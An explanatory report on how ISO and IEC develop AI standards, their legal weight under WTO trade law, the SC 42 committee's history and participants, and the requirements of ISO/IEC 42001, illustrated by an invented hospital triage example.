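# ISO and IEC standards for artificial intelligence and their role in intergovernmental AI governance

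## What ISO and IEC are, and why governments use voluntary standards

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) are private, non-profit associations based in Geneva. They publish international standards, which are documents that set out definitions, measurements, requirements or ways of working that people in different countries can share. IEC, founded in 1906, covers electrical and electronic technology. ISO was founded in 1947 and covers nearly everything else, from screw threads to food safety, though the two share responsibility for information technology. Their standards are voluntary unless a law or contract requires them, but governments still use them in regulations, public purchasing and trade disputes.

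SC 42, a joint subcommittee of ISO and IEC, has written standards for artificial intelligence since 2017. The best known is ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, which sets requirements for how an organisation manages the AI it makes or uses. The European Union, the G7, the OECD and the United Nations have each had to decide whether and how to use these standards. In 2026 the UN also received the first report of its own scientific panel on AI, which raises the question of whether standards can replace a scientific assessment made for governments or can only accompany one. The answer depends largely on who votes on a standard and what legal effect it has once published.

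### Members

ISO and IEC are associations under Swiss civil law, unlike treaty bodies, which states create by agreement and in which governments act for their countries. Their members are national bodies, one for each country, and no company or individual can join, as ISO explains. According to ISO's *Membership manual*, many members are part of their country's government structure or hold a government mandate, while others are private sector organisations. China's member is a state agency, while BSI in Britain and ANSI in the United States are private. A country's vote on a draft may therefore come from officials or from an association that has consulted companies, universities and consumer groups, and no parliament ratifies the result.

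ISO has three categories of member. Full members vote, and they may sell and adopt ISO standards at home. Correspondent members may also sell and adopt the standards, but they attend meetings as observers and cannot vote. Subscriber members only keep themselves informed. According to ISO's guidance to members, the Secretary-General admits correspondents and subscribers, the ISO Council decides on full membership, and all members pay fees. IEC runs a separate Affiliate Country Programme for newly industrialised and developing countries, in which 77 countries took part in 2024, according to IEC's *Growing participation*.

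The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the third large standards organisation in Geneva, is a UN agency based on a treaty, with 194 member states. Companies and universities can take part in its technical groups, but states hold the authority. Most ITU standards, called recommendations, are voluntary like those of ISO and IEC, but its Radio Regulations are a treaty that binds governments. A foreign ministry can vote directly in ITU, whereas in ISO it must work through its national body.

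### From proposal to publication

ISO and IEC committees follow the Directives, which ISO/IEC (2026) reissued as the first single set of procedures for both organisations. A national body chooses its role in each committee. A participating member, or P-member, must vote on every formal question and contribute to meetings. An observing member, or O-member, receives the documents and may comment. A P-member that misses votes, or that misses two successive meetings and appoints no experts, loses its status unless it meets its obligations after a reminder. In joint ISO and IEC committees, each country has one vote, even if different organisations represent it in ISO and in IEC.

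A committee may first study a subject that is not yet mature as a preliminary item, for up to 24 months. Work formally starts with a new work item proposal, which a national body, another committee or certain outside organisations can make. The P-members normally have 12 weeks to vote on it. It passes if two-thirds of those voting agree and at least four of the supporting countries promise experts, or at least five if the committee has more than 16 P-members. The requirement for experts keeps out projects that have wide support but too few people willing to write the standard.

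A working group then drafts the text. P-members appoint its experts, who act in a personal capacity and do not represent their countries. When the group agrees on a working draft, the secretariat circulates it as a committee draft for at least eight weeks. National bodies send comments, and the committee must answer each one. The aim at this stage is consensus, which in standards work means general agreement without sustained opposition on substantial issues from any important part of the interests concerned. It does not require unanimity. The committee's leadership decides whether an objector is important enough to count, and must try in good faith to resolve the objection, but it need not succeed. As ISO/IEC put it, "a sustained opposition is not akin to a right to veto," though an objector who loses can appeal.

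Every national body, including those that never joined the committee, then has 12 weeks to vote on the enquiry draft. If the draft passes and needs no technical change, it can go straight to publication. Otherwise the committee usually revises it and puts out a final draft for a six-week vote, during which nobody can alter the technical content. The votes and consultations alone take 38 weeks at their default lengths. A project that has not reached the final vote within 36 months lapses automatically, although the committee can obtain one extension of up to a year.

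To pass, the enquiry draft and the final draft each need at least two-thirds of the votes cast by P-members to be in favour, and no more than one-quarter of all votes cast, by P-members and others, to be against. Abstentions and negative votes without technical reasons do not count.

Suppose that 36 P-members vote on a draft, 26 for and 10 against. The 72 percent in favour meets the two-thirds condition. Twelve other national bodies also vote, eight for and four against, which brings the total to 34 for and 14 against. The draft fails because 29 percent of the votes are negative, and the limit is a quarter. It would pass if the committee persuaded two opponents to switch, which would bring the negative share down to exactly a quarter, or three to abstain.

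The two-thirds condition matters when the committee is divided, because votes from countries that did not work on a text cannot make up for too little support among those that did. If the 36 P-members had split 22 to 14 and thirty outside bodies had all voted yes, only 21 percent of all votes would have been negative. The draft would still have failed, because only 61 percent of the P-members supported it.

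Some ballots have come close to these limits. In the 2010 enquiry vote on ISO's guidance on social responsibility, which 26k-estimation (2010) analysed, 60 national bodies voted yes and 18 voted no, so 23.1 percent were against. Although 78.9 percent of P-members approved, the draft would have failed if two votes had changed from yes to no. ISO/IEC 29500, a file format for office documents, did fail its first ballot in September 2007. It had gone to JTC 1, the joint committee for information technology and the parent of SC 42. National bodies then met to deal with the comments and had 30 days to change their votes. Quality Digest reported that the draft passed with 75 percent of P-members in favour and 14 percent of all votes against. A blocking minority can therefore force a negotiation, but it can stop the draft only if enough of its members still vote no afterwards.

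A committee whose draft fails may revise it, abandon it or publish it with a lower status. A Technical Specification suits a subject still under development and needs only the two-thirds majority of P-members. A Publicly Available Specification meets an urgent market need, passes by simple majority and lasts six years at most. A Technical Report contains only information and must not contain requirements or recommendations. All of these documents carry ISO or IEC numbers and look similar, so readers should check which type an AI document is before treating it as an agreed rule. The committee must review a new full standard within five years, and each time it confirms the text it can postpone the next review by up to 12 years.

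### Kinds of standard, certification and accreditation

Standards differ in what they require. A terminology standard only defines terms. A test method describes how to measure something, such as the hardness of a metal, so that results from different laboratories are comparable, but it does not usually specify how hard the metal should be. A product requirement does set that kind of limit. IEC's safety standards for household appliances, for example, specify what a kettle must withstand. A management system standard sets requirements for how an organisation runs its processes. ISO 9001 does this for quality, ISO/IEC 27001 for information security, and ISO/IEC 42001 for AI.

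These types of standard are easily confused, and for AI the most important distinction is between product requirements and management system standards. A firm can meet a management system standard even if its product performs badly, provided it has the policies, reviews and corrections that the standard requires. Measuring how often a model makes mistakes takes a test method, and a product requirement can then set a maximum error rate.

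Certification is a written statement by an outside auditor that an organisation or, under some schemes, a product meets a standard's requirements. To certify a management system, the auditor examines documents, interviews staff and checks a sample of records. ISO writes the requirements but does not issue certificates. Independent certification bodies issue them and charge the audited organisation a fee.

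Accreditation is official recognition that a certification body is competent to certify. It generally comes from a national accreditation body, such as UKAS in Britain, which checks certification bodies against standards written for them. A company may also buy a certificate from an unaccredited body. The certificate can look the same, but no outside authority has checked that the body is competent.

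### How a voluntary text gains legal weight

Few governments have enough engineers to write every technical requirement for safe toys or reliable medical devices themselves, and national requirements that differ from other countries' make imports more expensive and exports harder. Regulators can instead start from an international standard that industry already knows. National bodies may republish ISO and IEC documents as national standards, and laws can then refer to them by number. IEC's *Participation and engagement* describes a mentoring project in which Brazil helped Cabo Verde identify the most relevant IEC standards for national adoption and use them as a basis for its regulations. The European Union goes further by presuming that those who follow its harmonised standards comply with the law.

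Trade law also gives governments a reason to use international standards. The Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade (the TBT Agreement), in force since 1995 as part of the *Agreement Establishing the World Trade Organization*, binds every member of the World Trade Organization (WTO). It distinguishes technical regulations, which are mandatory, from standards, which are voluntary. Under Article 2.4, where a government needs a technical regulation and a relevant international standard exists or is nearly complete, the government must use the standard, or the relevant parts of it, as a basis for the regulation. Article 5.4 imposes a parallel duty for official testing and certification procedures. A standard that companies are free to ignore can therefore still constrain a government that regulates the same subject.

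Under Article 2.5, a regulation that follows the relevant international standard is presumed not to create an unnecessary obstacle to trade, provided it serves one of the objectives listed in Article 2.2: national security, the prevention of deceptive practices, or the protection of health, safety or the environment. Another country can rebut this presumption, but it bears the burden of proof.

The TBT Agreement contains no list of the organisations whose standards count. In this it differs from the WTO's agreement on food safety and animal and plant health, which names them. To fill the gap, the WTO committee in charge of the TBT Agreement, on which all members sit, adopted six principles in 2000 for the development of international standards:

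- Transparency: the body publishes its work programme and drafts and leaves time for comments.
- Openness: relevant bodies of all WTO members can join without discrimination and take part at every stage.
- Impartiality and consensus: the procedure favours no supplier, country or region and seeks to reconcile opposing views.
- Effectiveness and relevance: the standard answers real regulatory and market needs and does not distort competition.
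- Coherence: standards bodies avoid duplicating or contradicting each other's work.
- Development dimension: developing countries get practical help to take part.

ISO and IEC cite the six principles at the front of their Directives and review published standards against them. For a decade it was unclear whether standards bodies were legally required to follow the principles, and most of what is known about this comes from two disputes over fish.

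#### *EC–Sardines* (2002)

A European regulation reserved the name "sardines" on preserved fish for one species, *Sardina pilchardus*, which lives mainly around European coasts. Peru exported a different species, *Sardinops sagax*. A standard of the Codex Alimentarius Commission, the food standards body of two UN agencies, allowed such fish to be sold as "sardines" with a qualifier, such as the name of a country. According to InforMEA, a UN portal on environmental treaties, the legal issue was whether a state could challenge a trade restriction with a norm that the WTO had not enacted. Peru was able to do so, and it won the case.

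The European side argued that only a standard adopted by consensus could bind it in this way. The WTO Appellate Body, then the highest body for trade disputes, disagreed. ISO and IEC include consensus in their definition of a standard, but the negotiators of the TBT Agreement had left the word out of theirs, and the judges took the omission to be deliberate. They added that standards bodies could still require consensus in their own procedures.

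They also partly defined the phrase "as a basis for". The European side had argued that a "rational relationship" between the standard and the regulation was enough. The Appellate Body called for "a very strong and very close relationship" and held that, at a minimum, the two must not contradict each other. A government also may not select only the convenient part of a standard. The European regulation matched the clause on *Sardina pilchardus* but contradicted the clause on other species, and both clauses concerned the use of the name. The duty applied to old laws as well as new ones, so the regulation's adoption before 1995 did not exempt it.

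The ruling helped governments that depart from standards on one point. The lower panel had required the European side to prove that the Codex standard did not suit its purposes. The Appellate Body reversed this and required the complaining country to prove that the standard is both effective (able to achieve the regulator's objectives) and appropriate (suitable for them). Peru met this burden because the evidence did not establish that consumers in most European countries had always taken "sardines" to mean a single species.

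#### *US–Tuna II* (2012)

The other dispute was about which bodies can issue international standards. The United States restricted the label "dolphin-safe" on tuna. Mexico relied on a looser definition from a regional agreement on dolphin conservation, the AIDCP, and argued that it was an international standard. The WTO Appellate Body held that an international standard must come from a body that has recognised activities in standardisation and is open to the relevant organisations from every WTO country. The AIDCP was not open enough, because countries outside the original group could join only if the existing parties invited them.

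The definition is otherwise broad. The body need not be a formal organisation, standardisation need not be its main function, and a single standard may be enough for it to qualify. The ruling in *EC–Sardines* depended on a standard from an intergovernmental commission, so bodies other than ISO and IEC can qualify. But membership must be open at every stage of a standard's development, and accession rules that disadvantage some countries in practice count against the body even if they look neutral on paper.

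The Appellate Body also raised the legal status of the six principles. The panel in the sardines case had treated them as a statement of policy preference, but the Appellate Body classed the decision of 2000 as a "subsequent agreement" between the parties, which under the general law of treaties must inform the reading of the TBT Agreement. A body that follows the principles will find it easier to show that its activities are recognised. *Tuna* (2012), a trade-law comment from the time, noted that the ruling allowed many kinds of body to qualify but applied closer scrutiny to the quality of their procedures. The judges declined to decide whether an international standard must rest on consensus, although the sardines ruling had seemed to settle that it need not.

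ISO and IEC are in a strong position under this test because they have national bodies from most of the world and written procedures built around the six principles. However, neither ruling examined ISO or IEC. A challenger could still argue that participation is less open in practice than in the rules, because some members cannot vote or because sending experts to years of meetings is expensive.

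#### What a state risks when it departs from a standard

Departing from an international standard is not in itself a breach, but the government loses the presumption of Article 2.5 and must explain its regulation if another member asks. If the regulation may significantly affect trade, the government must also notify other members of the draft and take comments. If another member brings a dispute and wins, the government must change the measure or face trade retaliation, such as higher tariffs on its exports. That threat has weakened because the Appellate Body lost its quorum in December 2019, and governments have since been able to leave a case without a final ruling by appealing against the panel report.

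Article 2.4 also contains the main exception. A government need not use a standard that would be "an ineffective or inappropriate means" of fulfilling its legitimate objectives, for instance because of climate, geography or fundamental technological problems. Article 2.2 lists legitimate objectives but does not limit governments to them, and in *EC–Sardines* the judges confirmed that each member sets the objectives of its own regulations. A government that wants stricter protection than a standard provides therefore has a credible defence, especially if it can document where the standard falls short. The duty also applies only where a relevant standard exists. If a standard covers how a company is managed and the law covers how accurate a product is, a complainant may struggle to show that the standard is relevant.

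The TBT Agreement is also limited to products and the processes and production methods related to them. Software inside a car or a medical scanner fits that description well enough, but a chatbot that a company runs on its own servers looks more like a service. Services come under a separate WTO agreement with looser language on standards. Neither fish case addressed this distinction, so the two rulings do not establish that trade law already obliges governments to base their AI rules on ISO and IEC standards.

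### Scientific assessment

A scientific assessment is an expert review of what is known, disputed and unknown about a subject, written to inform governments without prescribing policy. The usual model is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which reviews published research, states its confidence in each finding and responds to comments from other experts and governments. In February 2026, the UN General Assembly appointed 40 experts to a similar panel for AI, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. Nobody can comply with an assessment or be certified against it, and Article 2.4 does not oblige governments to base regulations on one. An assessment can still matter in trade law because Article 2.2 lists "available scientific and technical information" as a consideration in assessing risk. A government that finds an international standard too weak would need such evidence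 to defend a stricter rule.

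## 2017 to 2023: the AI committee, its first standards and who wrote them

JTC 1, the information technology committee of ISO and IEC, created SC 42 in 2017 at a plenary meeting in Vladivostok. It appointed Wael William Diab of the United States as chair. His term lasts until the end of 2027, according to ISO. ANSI runs the secretariat. The management boards of ISO and IEC still had to approve the new committee, and ISO's board sent comments. SC 42 answered them at its first meeting, in Beijing in April 2018, where it added societal concerns to its programme. The boards gave final approval in May, according to ISO/IEC JTC 1's *SC 42 Business Plan 2025* (2025).

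SC 42 writes general standards for AI and advises other ISO and IEC committees that deal with AI in their own fields, such as medical devices. It has five working groups:

- WG 1, foundational standards, covers terminology and the AI management system.
- WG 2, data, covers data quality and the big data projects that SC 42 took over from JTC 1 in 2018.
- WG 3, trustworthiness, covers subjects such as bias, robustness and explainability.
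- WG 4, use cases and applications, has collected more than 185 examples of AI in use.
- WG 5, computational approaches, covers the techniques themselves and how to measure their performance.

SC 42 also has six active joint groups with other committees, on testing, health, functional safety, natural language processing, finance and conformity assessment (checking whether products or organisations meet requirements).

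In December 2020, ISO listed SC 42 as having six published documents, 22 in development, 31 participating members and 16 observing members. By September 2025 the committee had published 40 documents and was working on 61 projects, and it had 49 participating and 26 observing members. In April 2026, the standards seller iTeh listed 45 published documents in its catalogue *ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42*. These totals include Technical Specifications and Technical Reports, which have a lower status than full standards. Of the eight documents that SC 42 published in the year to September 2025, four were full standards, two were Technical Specifications and two were Technical Reports.

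### The first four standards

Four early standards gave later work its vocabulary and general approach. None of them sets requirements for certification, as ISO/IEC 42001 later did.

**ISO/IEC 22989**, *Information technology* (July 2022), covers terms and concepts. It also divides the life of an AI system into stages, from inception to retirement, and names the parties involved. An AI producer designs and develops a system, an AI provider offers products or services that use it, and an AI subject is someone whom the system affects. These roles make it easier to specify in later standards who is responsible for what.

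Some of the definitions differ from ordinary usage. A system is "automated" if it functions without human intervention under specified conditions. It is "autonomous" only if it can change its own goal or intended domain of use without outside control. A driverless taxi that takes passengers where they ask to go is therefore automated but not autonomous. The standard defines general AI as a system that handles a broad range of tasks satisfactorily. Today's leading chatbots arguably meet this definition. A note adds that many people use the term for systems that can do everything a human can.

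SC 42 published ISO/IEC 22989 four months before the release of ChatGPT. A draft amendment adds terms for generative AI, such as "hallucination" and "prompt engineering" (iTeh, 2025). In April 2023 SC 42 supported a request to make the standard free, and ISO and IEC now offer it at no charge.

**ISO/IEC 23053** (2022) describes a generic system that uses machine learning. It separates the model from the data and software tools needed to build it, and covers the stages of work from collecting data through training and testing to operation. Engineers and auditors can use it to identify which part of a system they are discussing, but it contains no pass-or-fail test for systems.

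**ISO/IEC 23894** (2023) gives guidance on managing AI risks, adapted from ISO 31000, the general risk management standard. An organisation identifies what could go wrong, estimates how likely and how serious each risk is, compares it with its own criteria, and then treats and monitors the risks it finds unacceptable. For example, a bank that uses AI to assess loan applications would consider whether its training data reflect past discrimination. The bank would also decide how large a difference in error rates between groups is acceptable, because the standard sets no limit.

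**ISO/IEC 38507** (2022) is for boards of directors and other governing bodies. SC 42 wrote it with SC 40, the JTC 1 subcommittee for IT governance. Its main point is that a board remains accountable for decisions the organisation makes with AI, even those in which no person takes part. The board should therefore set policies on oversight, use of data, legal compliance and acceptable risk, and check that managers follow them.

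### How four texts came to define "AI system"

A law on AI applies only to what it defines as AI, so governments have taken particular interest in the definition of "AI system". The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly wealthy democracies, defined the term in a 2019 recommendation to governments. SC 42 published its own definition in 2022, the OECD revised its definition in November 2023, and the EU included one in the AI Act, which it adopted in 2024.

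| Element | OECD 2019 | ISO/IEC 22989 (2022) | OECD 2023 | EU AI Act (2024) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kind of system | machine-based | engineered | machine-based | machine-based |
| Objectives | human-defined | human-defined | explicit or implicit | explicit or implicit |
| Method | not stated | not stated | infers from input how to generate outputs | infers from input how to generate outputs |
| Outputs | predictions, recommendations, decisions | content, forecasts, recommendations, decisions | predictions, content, recommendations, decisions | predictions, content, recommendations, decisions |
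| What the outputs influence | real or virtual environments | not stated | physical or virtual environments | physical or virtual environments |
| Independence from people | varying levels of autonomy | varying levels of automation (in a note) | varying levels of autonomy | varying levels of autonomy |
| Change after deployment | not stated | not stated | varying levels of adaptiveness | may show adaptiveness |

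SC 42 very probably took part of its wording from the OECD. The OECD's 2019 text and the 2022 standard both contain the phrase "for a given set of human-defined objectives". The drafters knew the OECD's work, because an annex to 22989 matches the standard's life cycle with the OECD's. The OECD also gave a keynote at SC 42's plenary in spring 2021, according to ISO/IEC JTC 1 (2024). However, 22989 cites no source for its definition of "AI system", although it cites sources for other terms, such as "automation". The change from "autonomy" to "automation" looks deliberate, since few systems would meet the standard's strict definition of autonomy.

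Another part of SC 42's wording is closer to the European Commission's April 2021 proposal for the AI Act, which described AI as software that can "generate outputs such as content, predictions, recommendations, or decisions". SC 42's list is the same except that it has "forecasts" in place of "predictions". The Commission addressed SC 42's plenary in October 2021, nine months before 22989 appeared, but the two texts were being prepared at the same time, so the resemblance does not establish who copied whom.

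The background notes to the OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* explain the 2023 changes. The OECD added "content", which SC 42 and the Commission had already included, to make clear that the text covers generative AI. It also recognised that objectives can be implicit, as when a system learns from examples and nobody writes its goal down. It replaced "real" with "physical" for clarity and alignment. The European Parliament had used "explicit or implicit objectives" and "physical or virtual environments" in its version of the AI Act in June 2023, five months before the OECD adopted them. The OECD and the EU probably influenced each other.

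The OECD published its revised definition in full, and the final AI Act follows it almost word for word. IAPP's *OECD updates its definition of artificial intelligence* (2023), a news item from an association of privacy professionals, had relayed a report that the EU would do this. The Act's preamble gives alignment with international organisations as a reason.

The definition of an AI system in ISO/IEC 22989, published in 2022, now differs from EU law on two points. Read literally, it covers an ordinary spreadsheet that forecasts sales, because it does not require a system to infer anything. It also leaves out systems whose objectives nobody has defined. A company that uses 22989 to decide which of its products count as AI could reach a different answer from a European regulator. Governments preferred the definition they had negotiated at the OECD to the one from ISO and IEC.

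### What Peter Cihon expected of standards

Early advocates hoped standards would do much more than define terms. Peter Cihon, then a research affiliate at the Center for the Governance of AI in Oxford, made the most detailed case in *Standards for AI Governance* (2019). Cihon argued that the world did not necessarily need a new institution to reduce the risks of advanced AI, because ISO and IEC already had experts, procedures for reaching agreement and ways to spread the results. Cihon also argued that standards could build trust between rival laboratories. If two of them publicly committed to the same safety practices, each would learn something about the other without revealing its own research. In *AI & Global Governance* (2019), an article for the United Nations University that summer, Cihon called standards "a first step" towards guardrails on international competition.

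His argument depends on why companies follow standards. With Wi-Fi or the dimensions of shipping containers, everyone gains by doing what others do, so nobody has to police compliance. Cihon called these "network standards". With a pollution standard, the company bears the cost while other people benefit, so it has reason to ignore the standard unless regulators, customers or auditors make it worth following. Cihon called these "enforced standards". His main example was ISO 14001, on environmental management, which had more than 360,000 certificates in 171 countries in 2017, even though certification could cost over $100,000 per facility. He added that the standard had clearly not solved the larger environmental problems.

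For AI, Cihon expected pressure to come from trade law, government purchasing and large companies' demands on their suppliers. All of these affect goods and services for sale but have little effect on basic research inside a laboratory. He therefore thought a safety standard for such research unlikely unless AI researchers made a concerted effort to create one. He also noted that scholars disagreed about whether the TBT Agreement covers purely digital products.

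Some of Cihon's judgements about institutions have held up well. In 2019 IEEE, an engineers' association, was further ahead with AI standards than SC 42, which had only a few preliminary projects. Cihon still advised researchers to concentrate on SC 42, because governments wrote ISO standards into regulations and he could find no regulation that included an IEEE standard. SC 42 has since become a large committee whose work the EU, the OECD and others follow closely. He also suggested that the Partnership on AI, a forum founded by leading AI companies, should become a liaison organisation, and it now is one. But SC 42's process was slow. Its standards on terminology and machine learning were working drafts in January 2019 and did not appear until mid-2022.

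His view that standards need outside enforcement also has support. *Enhancing Trust Through Standards* (Sankaran, 2025) compares ISO's AI standards with regulation in the EU, Colorado and China, and concludes that voluntary standards work less well where the law does little to back them. Two of the documents it discusses, on bias and on ethical concerns, are Technical Reports, which contain no requirements, so better enforcement would not help much with those.

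Standards for safety in advanced AI research have made the least progress, as Cihon feared. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) repeated his observation that standards work concentrated on market efficiency and ethics, but it cited his paper as the source, so it is weak evidence that nothing had changed in five years.

By 2025 SC 42 had new projects on the risks of generative AI, the reporting of AI incidents and the testing of AI systems. But WG 5 listed a "potential AGI related topic" only under plans for five or more years ahead, and the joint group on testing put a specification for systems that keep learning after deployment in the same time frame. A laboratory training a frontier model today can get terms, general risk guidance and a management system from SC 42, but little guidance on when a model is too dangerous to train or release.

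### Who takes part

SC 42 has 75 national bodies, fewer than half of the 169 ISO members that Sankaran counts. SC 42 reports that a third of its member countries are developing nations and that the number of national bodies taking part grew by about 15 percent in the year to September 2025. ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) compares ITU's 194 member states with the 48 participating members that SC 42 then had. The comparison favours ITU because it measures a whole organisation against one committee of another, and because every national body can vote on an ISO and IEC enquiry draft. However, the committee has settled most of the text before that vote.

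A smaller group of countries leads the drafting. In September 2025 the committee listed 19 officer posts. The United States and Ireland held four each, Japan three and Britain two. China, Italy, France, Switzerland, Australia and South Africa had one each. All but China and South Africa are high-income countries. Ireland's share shows that a small country can gain influence if its experts are willing to do the work.

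Project editors, who prepare successive versions of a text and incorporate comments, were mostly European in the early years. When SC 42 reappointed editors for 11 projects in October 2020, four projects had British editors, two had German editors and two had French editors. India, Japan and China supplied one editor each. The editors of 22989 and 23894 came from Germany, and those of 23053 and 38507 from Britain. Editors choose much of the wording that others then have to argue against, but they cannot impose a text on the committee.

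African and Latin American countries are less visible. The parent committee, ISO/IEC JTC 1, listed 25 participating members for its May 2026 plenary, including Nigeria, South Africa and Brazil. Peru attended as an observer.

#### The costs

ISO and IEC do not pay the experts who write their standards, so employers or national bodies cover salaries and travel. SC 42 holds two plenaries a year. Nine of the first 15 had a physical venue, all in Asia, Europe or North America. The other six took place online during the COVID-19 pandemic. Meeting online removed travel costs, but some of these plenaries lasted about two weeks. About 250 people attend the current hybrid plenaries, half of them remotely.

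Participants spend most of their time on work between plenaries. A national body with two or three AI specialists can vote on all of SC 42's projects but cannot send someone to every drafting group. SC 42 has listed overlapping meetings and "call fatigue" among its problems, and it surveyed national bodies about their difficulties. Drawing on earlier research, Cihon wrote that participants need timely information about a committee's work and knowledge of its procedures, as well as technical expertise and money.

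#### Companies and civil society

Large companies can meet these costs most easily, and they also know the technology. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *What will the role of standards be in AI governance?* explains that the traditional model relies on industry for technical and practical knowledge. This causes few problems for a disc format such as Blu-ray, but standards often concern matters that also interest governments.

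There is little public evidence of which companies take part in SC 42. Cihon found in 2019 that, among leading AI organisations, only Google and Microsoft sat on the American mirror committee, which prepares the national position, and none sat on the British one. His count is now seven years old, and outsiders cannot easily repeat it for Britain. BSI (2022) names its mirror committee, ART/1, in the British edition of 22989 but provides the list of member organisations only on request.

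Consumer groups, trade unions and rights organisations can take part in SC 42's work through liaison. In June 2026 ISO listed 28 outside organisations in liaison with the committee. Seven were intergovernmental organisations or EU institutions, including the OECD, UNESCO, the WTO and the European Commission. Many of the rest were industry, technical or professional associations. Only three clearly represented consumers, workers or non-profit groups: Consumers International, the European Trade Union Confederation and the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law. The law centre's liaison status allows it to participate only at working-group level.

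#### The standards bodies' reply

ISO and IEC answer that people can influence a standard without a seat at a plenary. They can join their country's mirror committee, which in the United States is open to anyone the standards materially affect. Liaison organisations receive drafts, comment on them and send experts, and some can propose new work. The OECD proposed a project that is now part of SC 42's programme. The committee also holds free public workshops twice a year, and says that several of its projects began with ideas from them. Developing countries also have IEC's affiliate programme, outreach to national bodies and remote attendance.

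These measures make it easier to take part in the process than to change its result. Liaison organisations have no vote, so a trade union that objects to a draft must persuade national bodies to take up its objection. A mirror committee can take it up, but someone has to pay for the months or years of meetings in which its members work out a position. Countries without an active mirror committee are in an even weaker position, because they may have a vote but no experts to advise them how to use it.

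## December 2023: what ISO/IEC 42001 requires

ISO/IEC 42001 was the first international management system standard for AI. An AI management system consists of the policies, roles, risk processes and reviews with which an organisation controls the AI it makes or uses. The standard leaves each organisation to set its own limits on AI systems, but requires it to write them down, apply them and correct its mistakes.

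### Three years of drafting

SC 42 approved the project on 26 August 2020 and appointed Marta Janczarski of Canada as editor, according to ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42's *SC 42 Business Plan 2021* (2021). The committee chose a management system standard because outside bodies can audit and certify management systems. By September 2021 the text had reached the committee draft stage. In late 2022 BSI was collecting public comments on the enquiry draft, and the consultation was due to close very early in 2023, according to a notice on the AI Standards Hub, a British website. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, so SC 42 had done most of the drafting before generative AI came into wide use. The published text has no separate requirements for generative AI.

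National bodies voted on the final draft of ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Management system* (2023) from 6 October to 1 December 2023. The vote began 37 months after the project's approval, one month more than the current Directives allow without an extension. The standard came out on 18 December 2023, according to Genorma's catalogue entry for it (2023).

Some countries have since made ISO/IEC 42001 a national standard. India adopted it word for word in July 2024 as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Information Technology — Artificial Intelligence — Management System* (2024), and Slovenia published the ISO/IEC text in May 2026 after it became a European standard.

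Clauses 1 to 3 cover scope, references and definitions. Clauses 4 to 10 contain the requirements and have the same numbers and titles as in ISO 9001 on quality and ISO/IEC 27001 on information security. A company that already follows one of those standards can therefore extend its existing procedures to AI. In the text, "shall" marks a requirement, "should" a recommendation, and "can" a possibility.

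### Context and leadership (clauses 4 and 5)

An invented example shows how the clauses work. A hospital buys a model to sort patients in its emergency department. The model uses each patient's age, symptoms and vital signs to label them "urgent" or "can wait". The department sees 50,000 patients a year, including 5,000 emergencies. The worst error is a missed emergency, in which a patient who needs immediate treatment is told to wait. Nurses working without the model miss 4 percent of emergencies, or 200 a year.

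Under clause 4, the hospital identifies the internal and external issues that affect its use of AI, including applicable law. Like every organisation that follows the standard, it must also decide whether climate change is relevant. It determines its role, in this case as a customer using a system that another company developed. It lists the interested parties, such as patients, nurses, the supplier and the health regulator, and decides which of their requirements its management system will address.

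The hospital must also document the scope of its AI management system. The standard allows an organisation to cover only part of itself, and the hospital chooses its emergency department, so a second model that its radiologists use to read scans is outside the scope. The hospital could truthfully report that it conforms to ISO/IEC 42001 without having assessed the radiology model, so anyone relying on such a statement should read the scope first.

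Clause 5 requires top management to issue an AI policy, provide resources and assign responsibilities. The policy must include commitments to meet applicable requirements and to keep improving the management system. The organization must tell staff about the policy and make it available to interested parties "as appropriate". The hospital's chief executive signs a two-page policy that forbids staff to send a patient home on the model's output alone. The head of emergency medicine becomes responsible for the model, and a quality manager reports on its performance every quarter.

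### Risk and impact (clause 6)

#### Risk criteria

Clause 6 requires the organisation to set criteria that separate acceptable risks from unacceptable ones. It gives no values for them. The hospital adopts three limits:

- The department may miss at most 2 percent of emergencies, or 100 patients a year.
- It may miss at most 3 percent in any age group.
- It may label at most 20 percent of the other patients "urgent", or 9,000 a year, because false alarms take staff away from real emergencies.

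The hospital also has to set objectives for its use of AI, and these must be measurable if practicable. It aims to cut the median wait for emergency patients from 14 minutes to 8.

#### Risk assessment and impact assessment

The organisation then designs a risk assessment that gives "consistent, valid and comparable results" when repeated. The steps are much the same as those in ISO/IEC 23894, which is optional guidance. The organisation must consider the consequences of each risk for individuals and societies as well as for itself.

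The hospital tests the model on 10,000 past visits, 1,000 of them emergencies. At the supplier's default setting, the model misses 50, or 5 percent of the emergencies. That rate is above the hospital's limit and slightly worse than the nurses' record.

An AI system impact assessment is separate from the risk assessment, but the organisation must take its results into account when assessing risk. It examines how the system's deployment, intended use and foreseeable misuse could affect individuals, groups and societies. ISO/IEC 42005, a later standard, gives detailed guidance. Clause 6 sets no impact threshold for requiring an assessment, although the guidance in Annex B leaves the organisation to define when it carries one out. *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (Dhiman, 2026) nevertheless describes the assessment as a requirement for systems with high potential impact.

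The hospital's impact assessment breaks the results down by age, since Annex B recommends considering groups such as children and elderly people. In the trial, the model missed 20 (10 percent) of the 200 emergencies among patients over 80. The assessment also identifies the foreseeable misuse that nurses may accept the label "can wait" on a busy night without examining the patient properly.

The hospital must document these findings but does not have to publish them. It can share them, "where appropriate", with interested parties that the hospital itself defines.

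#### Risk treatment

To bring the risks within its limits, the hospital makes three changes and repeats the trial after each one. It lowers the score at which the model labels a patient "urgent". It has a nurse examine every patient the model labels "can wait" and allows the nurse to overrule the label. It has a doctor see every patient over 80 within 15 minutes of arrival.

| Set-up | Missed emergencies (of 1,000) | Missed among over-80s (of 200) | False alarms (of 9,000) |
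|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier's default setting | 50 (5%) | 20 (10%) | 900 (10%) |
| Lower alert score | 30 (3%) | 14 (7%) | 1,620 (18%) |
| Lower score and nurse check | 15 (1.5%) | 8 (4%) | 1,665 (18.5%) |
| Lower score, nurse check and doctor for over-80s | 11 (1.1%) | 4 (2%) | 1,710 (19%) |
| Hospital's limit | 2% | 3% | 20% |

With all three changes, the hospital meets its limits. It can expect about 55 missed emergencies and 8,550 false alarms a year. The designated managers must approve the treatment plan and the remaining risk, which means accepting those 55 missed emergencies in writing.

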